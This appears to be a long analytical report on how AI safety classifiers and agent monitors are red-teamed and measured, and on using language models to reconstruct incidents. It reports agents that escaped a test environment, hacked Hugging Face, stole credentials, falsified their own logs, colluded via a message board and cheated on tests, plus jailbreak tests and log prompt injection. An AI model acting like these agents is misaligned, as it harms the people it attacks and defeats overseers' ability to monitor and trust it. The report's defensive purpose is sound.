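Human attackers tested both generations of Anthropic's classifiers. The 2025 version used two classifiers, one to check the user's prompt and one to check the model's reply as it was generated. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

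Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak the guarded model. None of them got it to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, the best attempt succeeded on six questions. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it came from a fault in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the rest of the system. Testing the classifier alone would not have found that fault.

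The prototype refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use, so Anthropic trained improved classifiers. These raised the share of live traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the model with these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the developers had kept out of training, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the stricter prototype, not the improved classifiers, although the paper's summary lists that figure close to the 0.38%.

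The 2026 design changed what the classifiers read and how much work they do. An "exchange classifier" judges each part of a reply together with the prompt that led to it, because some replies look harmless when read alone. To reduce the cost, a probe first scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier built from the model Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

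final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The labels used to train the probe apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful reply often begins with harmless sentences, and the probe has to give a score before the reply is finished. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. In training, they weighted each token in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the average at that token, so the places with the highest averages counted most. The probe can then score a harmless opening as harmless without much penalty, and a single odd word is unlikely to stop a reply.

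Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four designs using eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers that scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. A language model graded the answers.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
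|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last design uses by far the least compute, and that measurement is solid. The evidence that it is also the most robust is thin, because it rests on testers finding only one vulnerability. If the design had been as weak as the first, they would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it had been only as strong as the third, they would have found one or none almost half the time. Both percentages depend on the queries being independent, but testers build on their earlier attempts. The researchers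 also changed the questions and the payment rules partway through.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design and found no universal jailbreak. There is reason for caution, because participants in the paid programme also found none for the third design, and experts outside the programme later found one with considerable effort.

The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 system, but the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement seems to come from something other than the new design. The 0.05% is also not strictly a false positive rate, because it includes justified refusals. At that rate, the system would refuse 500 of every 1,000,000 exchanges. If 10 of the million were real attacks and the system caught them all, 2% of its refusals would be correct. This may be acceptable for a chatbot, where a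 mistaken refusal annoys a user, but it would be a heavy burden if every refusal paged an incident responder.

### Government tests of safeguards and monitors

Government testers have also found that safeguards are improving but can still be bypassed. The UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported in December 2025 that AISI could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. In 2026, they found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes what may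 be the same exercise, in which getting past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours.

Measuring how many hours experts need to break a safeguard is more informative than recording a pass or fail, because it can show improvement even when every system eventually fails. But the result depends on who is testing and with what tools. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that it says produces universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. A technique like this can make earlier estimates of attack time obsolete even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

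The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST and since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In July 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center's attack got past several AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. The testers at first thought the weaknesses they had found were useless to an attacker and changed their minds only after further analysis, so the product would have passed a shorter test.

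*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. That number is weak evidence about classifiers, because developers often give the centre models with reduced safeguards so that it can measure what the models can do. Outsiders also can't check the results. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain AI systems were no longer public.

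Both governments' jailbreak tests measure whether a person can misuse a model. AISI has also begun to test monitors of agents. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) examined a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production. The researchers kept the tasks and deployment scenario the same and changed only how they produced the harmful test cases. With one method, the monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on how hard they had optimised the cases. Across different methods, each at its most effective, the miss rate ranged from 6.4% to 23.0%.

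At the company with 10 harmful actions a day, a detector with a miss rate of 0.5% would miss about 18 a year, and one with a miss rate of 23% would miss about 840. The people who review the alarms would hardly notice the difference, because at a false positive rate of 0.01%, precision would be 9% in the first case and 7% in the second. Operators therefore can't use the precision of their alarms to judge how much the detector is missing.

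The researchers developed all their test cases against other monitors, so the higher miss rates did not depend on practising against the one they were measuring. Someone with access to the real monitor might evade it even more often. But an ordinary agent may never produce anything as well disguised as the hardest test cases. Griffin and colleagues conclude that a measured miss rate is evidence about real use only if the tester can explain why the test cases resemble the behaviour the monitor will face. They regard making that explanation convincing as an unsolved problem.

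### From staged cases to real incidents

Staged test cases can contain signs that they were staged. For example, an agent in a monitor test may reason about a "side task" that appears nowhere in the instructions shown to the monitor. Such clues can affect the monitor's judgement but would be absent from real incidents. The monitor could therefore score well by recognising that a case was staged instead of recognising the harmful behaviour.

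Real incidents avoid this problem, but there are too few of them. Anthropic's new blocking monitors caught all three of its main incidents in testing, but even if those were a random sample of future incidents, the monitors' miss rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The sample also isn't random, because Anthropic could test only on incidents it had already found, and those may be easier to detect.

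People also disagree about labels. AISI found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in its hacking tests, depending on the model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of these cases and often described it as permitted. A model's opinion of its own conduct shouldn't decide the label, but human labellers will also disagree when a task's rules are ambiguous.

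AISI treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cheating. If a developer uses such a monitor's labels to test a newer detector, every case that the monitor missed and the detector catches will count as a false alarm, so the better detector may look worse. People could find some of the missed cases by reading a random sample of unflagged runs, but if incidents occur in two of every 100,000 runs, they would have to read about 50,000 runs for each incident they found.

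A detector may also have been trained on the test cases or similar ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defences trained on known attacks did not generalise to new ones. Cunningham and colleagues guarded against this by separating testers as well as cases. One set of about 7,000 attack exchanges came only from testers whose work had never been used in training, so the classifiers could not benefit from having learned a particular tester's style. They were less strict when they combined two detectors, choosing the weighting that gave the best result on the test set itself. This tends to inflate the result, though probably not by much here, since equal weights did almost as well in the best combination.

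Claims about past incidents have a similar weakness, as with OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have caught the July activity. In October 2026, Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour of agents running Claude Mythos 5 in an AISI test, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The agents had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a person into approving it. Anthropic's claim is plausible, but it can't replace a test on cases the developer hasn't seen. AISI's test can't settle the matter because the institute had deliberately switched off some of the safety filters, according to Help Net Security.

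Some models can also detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a literature review. If an agent restrains itself during tests, testers get few natural examples of misbehaviour and have to instruct it to misbehave. An instructed agent may write and act differently from one that misbehaves without prompting.

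The opposite mistake also occurs. AISI gave Mythos 5 repeated evidence that its target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, but the model did not attack less often. It justified continuing by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. A monitor that has learned to treat talk of simulations as a harmless feature of test transcripts would be badly prepared for such an incident.

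### Retesting after a change

An evaluation applies to one detector, with one threshold, watching one kind of agent. Changing the agent's model can invalidate the results. The three Claude models in Anthropic's main incidents responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.7 recognised the systems as real and kept attacking, Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet but then persuaded itself otherwise, and a newer research prototype stopped. A detector tuned to one model's reasoning could easily misread another's. The frequency of misbehaviour also changes between models. In simulations by the AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models, so a detector with the same miss rate would miss more attacks.

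A new model has different internal activations, so developers have to train a new probe and measure its errors again. The case for retesting is weaker for a separate classifier that reads only text. Cunningham and colleagues compared designs that guarded two different Claude models, and argued that the difference between the models hardly affected the result because robustness depends mainly on the classifier. This may well be true when people ask forbidden questions, because the harmful content is much the same whichever model writes it. The argument is less convincing for monitors of agents, since a new model may take different actions and reveal less in its reasoning, as Astra does.

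Few operators can pay for 1,700 hours of expert attacks after every update, but they can use cheaper tests for most updates. Rerunning a fixed set of old cases is cheap and shows whether an update has broken something that used to work. Operators can also measure a new false positive rate by running the detector silently on live traffic alongside the existing system, as Anthropic did for a month from 1 December 2025. Fresh adaptive attacks are more expensive, so an operator could reserve them for a new model family, a new set of tools or a redesigned detector.

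The fixed test set needs to be large. If an update raises a detector's miss rate from 2% to 5%, a test of 100 cases will still show two or fewer misses about 12% of the time, and the operator will conclude that nothing has changed.

Language-model monitors can also give different answers to the same case on different occasions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of this for agents that would also suit monitors. Each task is run several times, and its consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 when every run gives the same result and 0 when half succeed and half fail. The researchers also reword instructions, rearrange data and simulate faulty tools, then check how much performance falls. Across 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, so an operator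 should not assume that switching to a newer model makes a monitor more reliable.

Whether an operator can reduce misses by rerunning a monitor depends on how consistent the monitor is. A monitor that misses 10% of cases might miss the same cases every time, and then running it twice would not help. It might instead miss any given case on one run in ten, and then a second run would help a great deal. An average miss rate from single runs can't distinguish these two situations.

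The federal practices call for operators to attack their monitors using people and AI systems, have independent outsiders assess them, and check them again before restarting agents after an incident. It remains unsettled how often to repeat these checks in ordinary operation. Rao and colleagues list the best timing for monitoring as an open question.

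## Reconstructing an incident with language models

After a real alarm, the people responding need to know what the agent did, in what order, and whether any of it is still going on. A detector's score does not provide this information. For the July attack, it had to be found in millions of log entries. Two teams, one at Hugging Face and one working on OpenAI's premises, used language models to read most of them.

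### From raw logs to a timeline

In the earlier example, a company's agent copied a customer table to an outside storage service. Once the monitor has paused the agent, investigators first preserve the evidence. They copy the agent's trace, the database's query log and the storage service's access log to a place where neither the agent nor the repair staff can change them. They also compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. They must do all this before repairs start, since rebuilding a server usually erases its logs.

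Ordinary code then parses the copies. It converts all times to one time zone, decodes compressed text and gives every record a permanent number. A model could do this too, but code gives the same result on every run and costs almost nothing. In the OpenAI investigation, the server that agents had used as a message board held about 20 million files and directories. The agents had begun their messages with a common prefix, and a text search for it found 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of larger files, and after code had joined them, Wijk and colleagues had roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 messages left.

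What remains is usually too long for one model to read at once, so code splits it into chunks and gives each to a separate analyst. Splitting can hide an event when the evidence for it falls in different chunks. In the database example, the agent's remark that it wants to reach the data after the task may be in one chunk and the copy in the next, and each looks fairly innocent alone. Overlapping the chunks solves this when the two passages are close together. If they are hours apart, the second analyst needs notes on what came earlier, and those notes may be wrong.

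Each analyst extracts events in a fixed form that lists the time, actor, action and result, along with the record's number and exact words. The result needs its own field because a trace contains failed attempts as well as successes. Wijk and colleagues built a second database from the agents' traces that contained about 110,000 messages, while the board held just over 70,000 messages and files. They attribute some of the excess to duplicates and more of it to messages that agents tried and failed to post.

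Code merges the events by sorting them by time and joining those that share an identifier, such as a credential or a network address. A model can suggest other links, which the timeline should label as inferences. Finally, people check the raw records for every claim that a decision depends on. At the company with the copied table, a person should read the storage service's entries for the upload and any later download, but nobody needs to check the hundreds of routine queries the agent made beforehand.

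### Hugging Face's reconstruction

After hosted models refused the work, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), to run analysis agents over the intruder's whole action log. According to Hugging Face's July disclosure, the agents reconstructed the timeline, mapped the credentials that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. They also extracted indicators of compromise, clues such as file names and addresses that help staff find other affected machines.

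The credential map was probably the most urgent of these, because the intruder could use any credential they held to get back in. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution, which limits the harm if the analysts overlooked one.

A fuller account followed on 27 July in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The animated replay that Hugging Face published with it contains 17,613 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters and nine phases. The daily totals come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

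| Date | Main activity | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Escape from the test environment; remote control set up | 3,779 |
| 10 July | Reconnaissance | 1,135 |
| 11 July | Spread through servers and network | 7,677 |
| 12 July | Internal network and source code | 3,892 |
| 13 July | Copying data out, securing continued access, clean-up | 1,130 |

Of the 17,613 recovered actions, 28% took place in the first two days, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The company's own logs would have recorded little of that activity. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that Hugging Face combined its logs with others that investigators recovered from the outside server the agents used as a launchpad. The total includes only the actions that investigators could recover, so the true number may be higher.

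Grouping the actions reduced the reading less than one might expect, because the average cluster contains fewer than three actions. A person who spent one minute on each cluster would need about 105 hours to review them all.

Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for its analysts and does not describe how staff checked their findings. Some outside evidence is consistent with its timeline. SC Media's article describes two public repositories where the agents had stored working material. Its authors' monitoring system catalogued 544 objects there, retrieved 510 and independently recorded when they were uploaded. The uploads ran from the evening of 11 July to the early hours of 12 July, overlapping with the busiest day in Hugging Face's reconstruction. They cover less than nine of the campaign's roughly 108 hours, so most of the timeline has no such check.

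The analysis also left open whether the systems contained real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at the security training institute SANS, writes that the agents had scattered code from their hacking test around the systems, and that responders could not distinguish it from rootkits. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee co-wrote the post-mortem that he is summarising, and he tells readers to discount his enthusiasm. His advice to rebuild when the attack path is doubtful is sound for recovery, because rebuilding from clean copies works even if nobody knows what happened on the old machines. But it doesn't reveal whose data the intruder read, so a company still needs to reconstruct the incident before it can notify anyone.

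### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, about topics including the agents' instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

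Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did the analysis, and each often directed a tree of sub-agents. A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages by project. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on Sol. The other 95% ran on a research model that the investigators could not query, because OpenAI had blocked access to it for everyone, including its own researchers.

They began with about 80 traces and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of known intrusion steps. Such a search mostly finds misconduct that somebody already understands. To find out how much was missing, an analyst took random messages from the board and looked for the traces of the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the 285 traces held roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for any agent that had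 accessed the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 traces.

The investigators then traced another 100 random messages. An analyst found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more, which left one unexplained. One failure in 100 is compatible with up to about 4.7% of messages having authors outside the set, so the result roughly supports the investigators' estimate that the set accounts for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. But many traces lacked some of their agent's actions, and the investigators put the share of activity they could read at a little over 90%. A language model did the matching under instructions to keep trying after a failure, so it may have made false matches, which would make the set look more complete than it was.

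The traces had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock, for example in a web server's reply. If the 100th entry shows 14:00 and the 120th shows 14:10, the 110th gets 14:05. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where times are easy to estimate. The worst error was about nine hours, which is large enough to place a cause after its effect.

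Most of the headline findings came from 12 sweeps, each of which searched every trace for one kind of behaviour. Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another analyst read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, then wrote a report. The often-quoted figure of about 700 attacking agents comes from one of these sweeps. Such counts depend heavily on how the model interprets its instructions. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents were interested in falsifying their own records, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. The figure of 700 is probably more reliable, because taking part in an attack on a named company is easier to recognise than an interest in falsifying records.

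The three investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, along with passages from many traces. Analysts chose most of the passages, OpenAI's researchers suggested some, and others were random. The investigators also spoke in depth with nine of those researchers. They could not read everything the analysts wrote, which came to well over a thousand pages. They had little time to read the results of several sweeps, including one on evading security monitoring.

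### How reconstructions go wrong

Language models used as analysts leave out events. In the OpenAI investigation, an early chart was missing a lot of data, and nobody noticed for some time. A search for deception missed the agents' falsification of their own records, which came to light only in follow-up work. A later search specifically for falsification also missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. Omissions matter more when an event makes sense only as part of a chain. If an analyst has an independent 90% chance of catching each event, it will catch every step of a three-step chain only about 73% of the time.

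Outsiders can sometimes fill gaps. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published by a separate team on 25 September, draws only on public information. It describes many behaviours that it calls previously unknown, and reports that agents searched Hugging Face's Slack for information about their test. The companies may have known some of this but not published it.

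Invented links are harder to spot than omissions, because the events at either end are real. Hugging Face's 6,280 clusters form about 19.7 million possible pairs. If a model compared every pair and linked only one in 10,000 unrelated pairs, it would add nearly 2,000 false links. As with false alarms, the remedy is to compare fewer pairs and require stronger evidence for each link. A shared credential is strong evidence, and it was how OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible, according to the software developer Simon Willison, who cited an OpenAI conference talk. By his account, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because somebody had used them in the attack.

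Shared words are much weaker evidence. Many of the board's messages contained the label "PHASEONE", which Wijk and colleagues took for a phase of a joint project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. Another of their analysts reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. A model that has to produce a continuous story may also supply a cause where the records contain none, so a good timeline needs to allow for unknown causes. For example, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators write that they don't know why.

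Summaries of summaries lose qualifications that a decision may depend on. If each level of summary preserves a particular caveat 90% of the time, the caveat survives four levels about 66% of the time. Successive summaries can also each understate the same problem. One agent in the July attack used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the change. A reader of the two summaries would have thought the matter fairly minor, and would have had to return to the original record to correct the account.

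The last common error is to treat a lack of evidence in the logs as proof that nothing happened. Suppose the logs cover 90% of what the agents did, and a search finds 80% of the relevant events in them. The chance of finding a single event is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, which leaves a 28% chance of missing it. If the event happened ten times and each miss was independent, the chance of missing all ten would be about three in a million. An empty result is therefore good evidence against a common behaviour but poor evidence against something that needed to happen only once, such as deleting a file.

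Gaps are not always random, because an agent that interferes with its own recording creates a gap where an investigator would most want to look. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages from the board but found no case where one succeeded. They concluded that serious alteration was unlikely but could not rule it out. Agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that ran the board by 19 July, and the researchers' copy of the board dated from 20 July.

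### What an agent's trace can prove

A trace combines the infrastructure's records of tool calls and their results with what the agent writes itself, including its reasoning, messages and comments on its work. Investigators normally trust the infrastructure's records, but even this is unsafe if the agent can reach the recording system. In the OpenAI investigation, at least 96 of the traces, about 7%, contained tool-call records that the agents had deliberately falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but acknowledge that a good enough forgery might not show in a trace.

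The agents wanted to fool the test's automated scorer, and the investigators found no sign that they were trying to deceive people in the same way. The agents believed that the scorer would read their traces to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents' reasoning is therefore good evidence of what they believed, but not of how the test worked. An analyst that copied statements from the reasoning into the timeline would have reported a check that didn't exist.

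Other text can mislead unintentionally. Lee describes evidence full of agents' monologues and warns responders to expect large amounts of made-up material. An agent may write that it has gained access to a server when the command failed, or describe a plan that it never carried out. Only the result of the command, preferably as the server recorded it, can show whether the agent gained access.

An agent's explanation of its motives is also a claim. OpenAI calls the July agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluations. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face qualifies its theory about stolen solutions with "as far as we were able to infer". Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents were mainly studying the scorer, and some of the support for this doesn't depend on the reasoning text. The agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers before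 they turned to Hugging Face, so stolen solutions would have been of limited use to them.

How far investigators can trust an agent's written reasoning depends partly on whether the agent expects anyone to read it. The July agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not see their reasoning, and a sweep found no sign that they had tried to manipulate it, which makes their candour more believable. According to Inc. Russia, the chief executive of Embroidery, a company that sells monitoring systems, calls such reasoning the most reliable indicator of a problem. This may be true of the July agents, but it would be much less true of an agent that had learned that investigators read its reasoning, or of Claude Mythos 5, whose reasoning repeatedly gave a false account of where it was.

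Text in a log can also influence the model that reads it, most simply through a prompt injection, such as a line that tells the model to ignore the next section. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose trace it was reading, and the investigators worry that this made their anecdotes too charitable. The model also has to read persuasive messages without being swayed by them. The July board was full of such messages, including some in which agents pressed others to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in.

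Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was forbidden, and Wijk and colleagues thought that reading about this might make collusion more salient to it. They noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident they would have detected one.

### Protecting the evidence

The best protection is to check traces against logs from the receiving system. If an agent's trace contains a sent email, investigators can confirm it in the mail server's log, and an agent that had falsified its trace would have to break into the mail server as well. Investigators can also list the events that appear in the server's log but in no trace, much as the message-tracing test did, and then look for the missing agents. Receiving systems keep limited detail, though. A mail server's log can confirm that a message was delivered without showing why the agent wrote it.

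Operators can also protect logs with append-only storage, which lets programs add records but not edit or delete old ones. In addition, each record can include a hash of the previous one. Anyone who alters a record must then recompute every later hash to hide the change, and an investigator can detect this by comparing the latest hash with a copy kept elsewhere. Neither measure helps if an agent can falsify a record before it is stored, and neither helps much if the agent has administrator permissions on the storage system. The logging system therefore needs credentials that no agent can access.

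Treating log text as data means never treating anything in a log as an instruction. The operator marks where the log begins and ends, tells the analyst that any commands inside are evidence, and accepts answers only in the fixed form for events. Models still sometimes obey injected text, and in adaptive tests Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they tried. The operator therefore also has to limit what a compromised analyst can do. The analyst only needs to read copies of the logs, so it can work without live credentials, internet access or permission to change the originals.

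It also helps to have one analyst read only the tool calls and their results, and another read the reasoning. The first never sees the agent's justifications, so they can't influence its account. The differences between the two accounts give a person a short list of places to check. This doubles much of the reading, so it may be practical only for the most serious incidents.

Each finding should include a quotation and the number of the record it came from. Ordinary code can quickly confirm that the quoted words appear in that record, which catches invented evidence, but it can't confirm that they support the finding. "SUCCESS" in a log might be the output of a real attack, a line from a test script or an agent's premature claim of success. A person still has to read the important quotations in context, and Wijk and colleagues found that reasoning snippets were hard to interpret without a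 lot of context.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the public version paraphrases others. Outside readers therefore have to take some of the interpretation on trust.

### Network logs and the argument from scale

According to Inc. Russia, Willison would rather rely on detailed network logs and traditional analysis tools than on AI monitors, because a misbehaving model might suspect that another model is watching and try to deceive it. He also thinks that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic monitored its network carefully enough. In a July blog post, Willison (2026) wrote that he was puzzled that OpenAI had not noticed such a thorough escape, since he would have expected it to watch network traffic closely.

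The July record offers good support for his position. Conventional monitoring produced all three automated alerts that OpenAI received, and a network log contains no arguments that could persuade its reader. It can show that one machine contacted another, when it did so, and how much data it sent. Investigators can search it with rules, and two who run the same search will get the same answer.

Somebody also has to read the text. According to the report that Greenblatt co-wrote, a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time the investigators had. Inc. Russia's secondhand summary is less exact. It reports Greenblatt as saying that the volume of data made it physically impossible to work out what had happened without AI, and it gives the number of coordinating agents as about 12,000, ten times the investigators' own figure.

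Most of the traces were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million, then 1,300 traces contain about 3 billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 years of full-time work. A hundred people would have needed about a year, and they would also have had to combine their notes. At the highest rate that OpenAI allowed the investigators, 400 million tokens a minute, models could process the same text in about ten minutes.

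Network logs would have shortened the work but not replaced it. The agents sent their messages to a server they had permission to use, so a record of the connections alone would not have revealed that they were planning an attack. Hugging Face had server logs and recovered commands, much the kind of evidence Willison prefers, and still needed language models to analyze it quickly. Its technical timeline, in a passage Willison quotes, lists the growing volume of evidence among the problems AI attackers create for defenders.

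Willison's preference therefore makes most sense as a rule about which record to believe when two disagree. If an analyst concludes from a trace that no data left the company, but the network log contains a large upload, the investigators should believe the network log. The log doesn't show why the agent made the upload, so to find that out they will need the trace and a model to help read it. Wijk and colleagues accepted less reliability in exchange for this kind of explanation. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of their analysts' errors, and they are less confident in their account of the July attack than in their accounts of simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

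## How accurately language models identify the cause

A timeline puts the events of an incident in order but doesn't show which of them caused the harm. An investigator also has to work out which step or component failed and what would have prevented the harm. A language model can describe what happened correctly and still be wrong about the cause, so an accuracy figure means little unless we know what the test measured.

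### One failure, three questions

Suppose three agents share a company's database maintenance, and their trace contains five steps.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Receives a task: delete expired orders from the test database |
| 2 | Lookup agent | Searches the settings and returns the address of the live database |
| 3 | Planner | Passes on the address and requests the deletion |
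| 4 | Database agent | Deletes 40,000 rows |
| 5 | Planner | Reports that the task is complete |

An analyst who reports that the database agent deleted 40,000 live orders at step 4 has correctly described what happened. It would be wrong to name step 4 as the failure, though, because the database agent did what the planner asked with the address it received. The decisive mistake was at step 2. The company could prevent a repeat by using a credential that can't delete live data, which would have stopped the deletion whichever agent made the mistake. No such credential appears in the trace.

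The fault may also lie outside the agents, for example if the settings file itself listed the wrong address and the lookup agent read it correctly. *TRACE* (2026) includes test cases like this. In one, an instruction file contains an outdated spending limit of $50,000 instead of $25,000. An agent therefore misroutes a $45,000 invoice, and at later steps it ignores two signs that the invoice needs a review. An analyst that looked for the first suspicious action would probably blame one of those later steps.

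### Working out what happened in an attack

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 25 attack scenarios from platforms that train junior security analysts. The models answered 229 questions by examining network captures, memory dumps, malicious files and logs with ordinary forensic tools. The researchers rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer. For example, they asked whether there was any evidence of a port scan instead of asking which address had carried it out.

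Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 82% of questions right per scenario, but it answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 scenarios. GPT-5 averaged 81% and fully solved five. The scenarios had about nine questions each, so a model with 82% accuracy would have fully solved about four if its errors were spread at random. Claude solved more because its errors were concentrated in the harder scenarios.

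Claude and GPT-5 were both better at recognising an attacker's activity than at explaining how it began. Both correctly answered at least 90% of the questions about scanning, but Claude correctly answered about 71% and GPT-5 67% of those about how the attacker first got in. These groups contain only 12 and 23 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The newer models also failed differently. GPT-4o failed on 45% of questions, and in more than half of those failures it gave up. GPT-5 failed on 19% and almost never gave up, and about three-quarters of its failures were wrong answers. Investigators can easily see when a model has given up, but a wrong answer looks just like a right one. As models improve, their errors may therefore become less frequent but harder to detect.

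All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the progress between them suggests that current ones would score higher.

### Finding the failed component in an outage

More recent results cover ordinary software outages. When one service in a large system fails, the services that depend on it also return errors, and staff have to find the source among hundreds of components. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes OpenRCA, a benchmark published in 2025 that tests whether a model can identify the faulty component, the reason for the fault and the time it began. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the best model initially solved about 11% of the benchmark's 335 cases.

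In November 2026, *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* reported almost the same score for much stronger models, with Claude Opus 5 at 10.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 10.6%. But in October, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that current models could name the right component in about 87% of cases.

Both scores can be accurate, because the two studies measured different things. The November test counted an answer as correct only if every requested element was right, while the October study by Bi and colleagues scored only the component. The November test also gave each model a fixed prompt prepared by other software, whereas the best method in the October study let the model search the data with its own code. The cases overlap only partly, and it isn't possible to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap in scores.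 A current model can usually identify the right component if it can search freely, but it is much less likely to get the component, reason and time all correct from a prepared summary.

Bi and colleagues used 90 cases from eight public collections, including OpenRCA and ITBench, another benchmark of IT failures. They gave every method the period of the outage, a normal period before it, a list of components and the recorded data. This table shows how often the first component that a model named was a true cause:

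| Method | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, writing its own analysis code | 68.9% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| An agent writing database queries | 68.5% | 84.1% | Not tested |
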